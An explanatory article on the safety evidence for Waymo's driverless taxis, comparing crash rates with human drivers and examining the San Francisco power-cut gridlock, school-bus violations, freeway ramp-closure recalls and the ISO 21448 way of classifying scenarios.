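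Waymo's driverless taxis drove about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes, close to the 82% that Waymo reports for injury crashes.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap is probably because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property. The benchmarks may also contribute, since IIHS used regional mileage and Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts its taxis serve. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024.

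How Austin compares with Phoenix also depends on which crashes are counted. Jang's earlier estimates, which include minor crashes, put Waymo's crash rate in Austin at more than three times its rate in Phoenix. Waymo's injury rate is now slightly lower in Austin than in Phoenix, though the two comparisons cover different periods.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, takes another approach that does not require mileage, asking whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang lists no employer or source of funding. A language model assigned each crash to a federal category based on the company's description. Jang then compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, or only the driverless ones among them, with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

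Two differences between driverless and human-driven cars appeared under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. Both results fit the large reductions that Waymo reports in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The turning result is less secure because it depends on how the language model classified the crash descriptions, which the federal data provide no direct way to check.

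Other differences disappeared, such as the one in serious reversing crashes. Jang first counted a crash as serious if any vehicle needed towing, which gave driverless cars ten times the human share of serious reversing crashes. But companies often tow a driverless car that is barely damaged, for instance because a sensor has stopped working. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no serious reversing crashes remained.

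Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, which explained about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars caused injuries. Empty cars probably explain some of Waymo's 82% reduction too. But Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

A difference in the mix of crash types cannot show which group crashes more often. Suppose single-vehicle crashes are 10% of human drivers' crashes and 5% of a fleet's. The fleet may have fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile, or it may have just as many per mile and far more crashes of other kinds. To tell which is true, we need to know how many miles each group drove.

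The two approaches can be compared on rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Those rates are 9% and 60% of the human ones, which gives a ratio of 0.15 crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead to each crash in which it was hit from behind. Jang's ratio for the more serious rear-end crashes was 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. The lower rate of being hit is also evidence against the suspicion that the taxis avoid collisions by braking so sharply that other drivers hit them.

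None of these analyses is fully independent of the companies. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and both they and Jang used crash reports that the operators wrote. The wording of those reports can affect the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the written descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to calculate the ratio.

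### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 taxis in the city stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some of the taxis were in the way of emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

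Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that its plan is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

The assumption that staff would answer promptly had held during smaller power cuts, but it failed in this one. Suppose staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and the cars normally send 500, so nearly every car gets a quick reply. If a power cut raises requests to 2,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 800 an hour. After 15 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 10 minutes.

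The delay depended on how many other cars needed help at the same moment, and a single power cut had caused all of them to request it. An engineer would not have discovered this by testing one car at one dark signal, or even at 1,000 dark signals on different days.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested this too in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, and added that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Smith also noticed that some taxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered would have mattered. Waymo later confirmed the backlog, but its account does not establish whether any of these other problems occurred.

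Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human help, but it also makes the cars depend on that information being timely, and on their own decisions in cases they would previously have referred to a person. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for emergency crews.

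### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after reports that Waymo's cars were breaking traffic laws around school buses. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

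Waymo voluntarily recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. A recall of driverless cars can consist entirely of a software update. Waymo said it had finished installing this one by mid-November and that the cars would now slow down properly and remain stationary.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete. The query will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is still open, so NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

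The assumption is that the new software would keep the cars stationary in the situations they later encountered. If the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones, the software did not do what Waymo designed it to do, which is an internal fault. If they involved an arrangement of bus, road and traffic that the engineers had not considered, the fault was in the engineers' model of how these encounters happen. Repeating the original incidents could expose the first fault, but engineers would need a wider sample of encounters to find the second.

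Even if most incidents came after the repair, their rate may have fallen. Waymo's cars drove more than half as many miles in the first half of 2026 as in all previous years together, so they probably met many more buses. Suppose they illegally passed 10 buses in 1,000 encounters before the repair and 15 in 6,000 afterwards. The number of violations would have risen, but the rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.25%. That would be an improvement, though a regulator could still consider the repair inadequate if the cars continued to drive past children.

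### Closed freeway ramps

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. According to the recall notice that NHTSA posted, the software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo reviewed the incidents and temporarily restricted where its taxis could drive.

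A car that plans a route along a ramp depends on the ramp being open or on its software recognising that it is closed. At these sites, the ramps were closed and the software did not recognise this. Construction crews change road layouts often and may mark a closure with different combinations of signs, cones and barriers. A driver can usually work out the purpose of an arrangement they have never seen, but software that has learned from examples may recognise one arrangement and miss another.

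A car also cannot check the assumption with the same sensors and software that failed to recognise the closure. An independent check would need other information, such as a road agency's list of closed ramps or reports from cars that had already passed the site. Restricting the taxis' routes was a more dependable temporary measure because it did not require the cars to recognise closures.

### Known and unknown scenarios

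ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when no component has broken. A camera may work as its maker intended and still fail to make out a sign in low sun, or a specification may omit a situation that cars will encounter. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them could be hazardous.

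| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers have identified the scenario, and the car handles it safely | Developers have identified the scenario, and the car may cause harm |
| **Unknown** | Developers have not identified the scenario, but the car would handle it safely | Developers have not identified the scenario, and the car may cause harm |

Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or keeping the car away from it. To find unknown scenarios, they analyse the system, run simulations and drive in varied conditions. They cannot prove that they have found them all, so they must also show that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

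Crossing a single dark signal was a known scenario for Waymo, which believed that its cars handled it safely. Hundreds of cars requesting help at once was a different scenario. It is unclear whether Waymo's engineers had considered it, but others had considered something similar. Bryant Walker Smith called the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable" and had joined another scholar in urging emergency plans that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee had also recommended planning for emergencies. The scenario could therefore have been predicted, and if it was unknown to Waymo, that was because nobody there had looked for it.

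Passing a stopped school bus was a known hazard by October 2025 at the latest. The incidents after the repair could belong in either the known or the unknown hazardous category. If the software failed in circumstances that Waymo had already identified, the hazard was known and the repair was incomplete. If a new combination of circumstances caused the failures, that combination was an unknown hazard until it occurred. NHTSA's inquiry into the causes may show which.

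Ramp closures are also an ordinary part of driving, so the general scenario was surely known, but the particular arrangements that the software failed to recognise may not have been. They became known hazards after Waymo reviewed the incidents in April and May. The company then responded in both of the ways available for a known hazard, first restricting where the cars drove and then recalling them.

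The classification therefore depends on how precisely people describe a scenario. "Dark traffic light" was known and mostly safe, while "dark traffic lights across a third of the city, with 1,000 taxis on the road" was hazardous. A developer with a short list of broad scenarios can mark them all as known and still have examined very little. It is more informative to record which variations the engineers tested, including how many cars need help at once.

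### A new city or a new type of road

A company extends its operational design domain when it starts service in another city or lets its cars drive on freeways or in snow. Its existing record then covers only part of the new domain.

Waymo argues that its results increase confidence in its process for deciding when a car is ready, and that this process should produce similar results in new areas. Its five areas give this some support, since each was once new and each now has an injury rate at least 65% below the human benchmark. The reductions are above 80% in Austin and Atlanta, which have the fewest miles.

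But the five areas are a limited sample. Waymo acknowledges that none of them gets much snow, so neither its own record nor the human benchmark includes much driving in it. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that the taxis use only roads mapped in advance. A company can map a new city before it starts service, but it still has to learn how people there drive, park and mark roadworks.

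Insurers face this problem when they price insurance for a city where a fleet has never driven. Jang designed a statistical model that estimates a city's crash rate partly from its own record and partly from the records of other cities. With data from 116 million miles of driving in four cities, the model gave a city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight. It could also give more weight to cities with similar roads, intersections and numbers of pedestrians. But Jang calculated that it would take data from about twelve cities to detect whether this measure of similarity improved the estimates.

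The software also changes. A new version may perform better in Phoenix but worse among San Francisco's more closely spaced intersections, and an average over all cities could hide the decline. Waymo's published comparison combines all the versions the company has used. Waymo says dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. Instead, it evaluates each new version before release, so confidence in the latest version depends partly on those internal tests.

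The freeway incidents show that a fleet can move onto roads its published record doesn't cover. Waymo's comparison includes only surface streets because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. The 82% reduction is therefore not direct evidence about freeways, where cars travel faster and a driver who fails to notice a closed ramp may have little time to correct the mistake. A company that starts using freeways needs a separate human benchmark for them and should also check situations that are rare or absent on city streets.

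### A low average crash rate and a repeated failure

Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still repeatedly make a mistake that most drivers would recognise as dangerous. The cars had about 183 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers over the same distance. If each of the 25 school-bus violations documented in Austin and Atlanta had injured a child, and none of these injuries was already in the record, the total would rise to about 208, and the reduction would fall only to 80%.

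If a car passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone, the violation does not appear in the injury figures. The figures also miss a taxi that blocks an ambulance or drives into an empty construction zone. Waymo counts collisions with its stationary cars, but delaying an emergency crew may harm a patient without causing a crash.

Failures of this kind can also be more widespread than human mistakes. Thousands of taxis running the same software may all misunderstand a school bus in the same circumstances, whereas one driver's misunderstanding does not spread to other drivers. The shared software also makes these failures easier to fix, because one good update can correct the whole fleet.

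A regulator therefore has reason to investigate a specific failure even when the average is good. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a car can fail in a certain way. To estimate how often it fails, the regulator also needs the *exposure*, the number of opportunities the cars had to fail. For crashes in general, this is usually miles driven. For the three incidents, it would be the number of stopped school buses, dark signals or closed ramps the cars encountered.

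In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn against using incident reports to compare safety, with driverless cars as their main example. A larger fleet has more opportunities to crash, and a fleet in difficult surroundings may crash more often than an equally capable one elsewhere. Companies also differ in how much they can detect and record.

The federal crash reports illustrate the first problem. The IIHS researchers found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough for a police report, some of them with a human supervisor in the car. They also found 50 such crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other driverless car companies. These counts do not show which company's cars were safest, because neither Cruise nor Zoox published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. If Cruise had driven half as far as Waymo, for example, its crash rate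 would have been higher even though it had fewer crashes.

Waymo reported more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals during the power cut but not how many cars became stuck, so the failure rate is unknown. It would be about 1% if 70 cars became stuck and about 9% if 700 did. Even an exact rate would not show how much disruption the failures caused, since ten cars stuck at quiet corners may cause less trouble than two on the route to a hospital.

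Waymo could search its cars' recordings for every encounter with a school bus flashing its red lights and report how many times the car stopped and stayed stopped. It should not rely only on the driving software to identify these encounters, because any bus the software failed to recognise would be missing from both the count of violations and the total number of encounters. Cameras on the buses could provide an independent count. A comparison with human drivers would need the same count for them, preferably from the same buses on the same routes.
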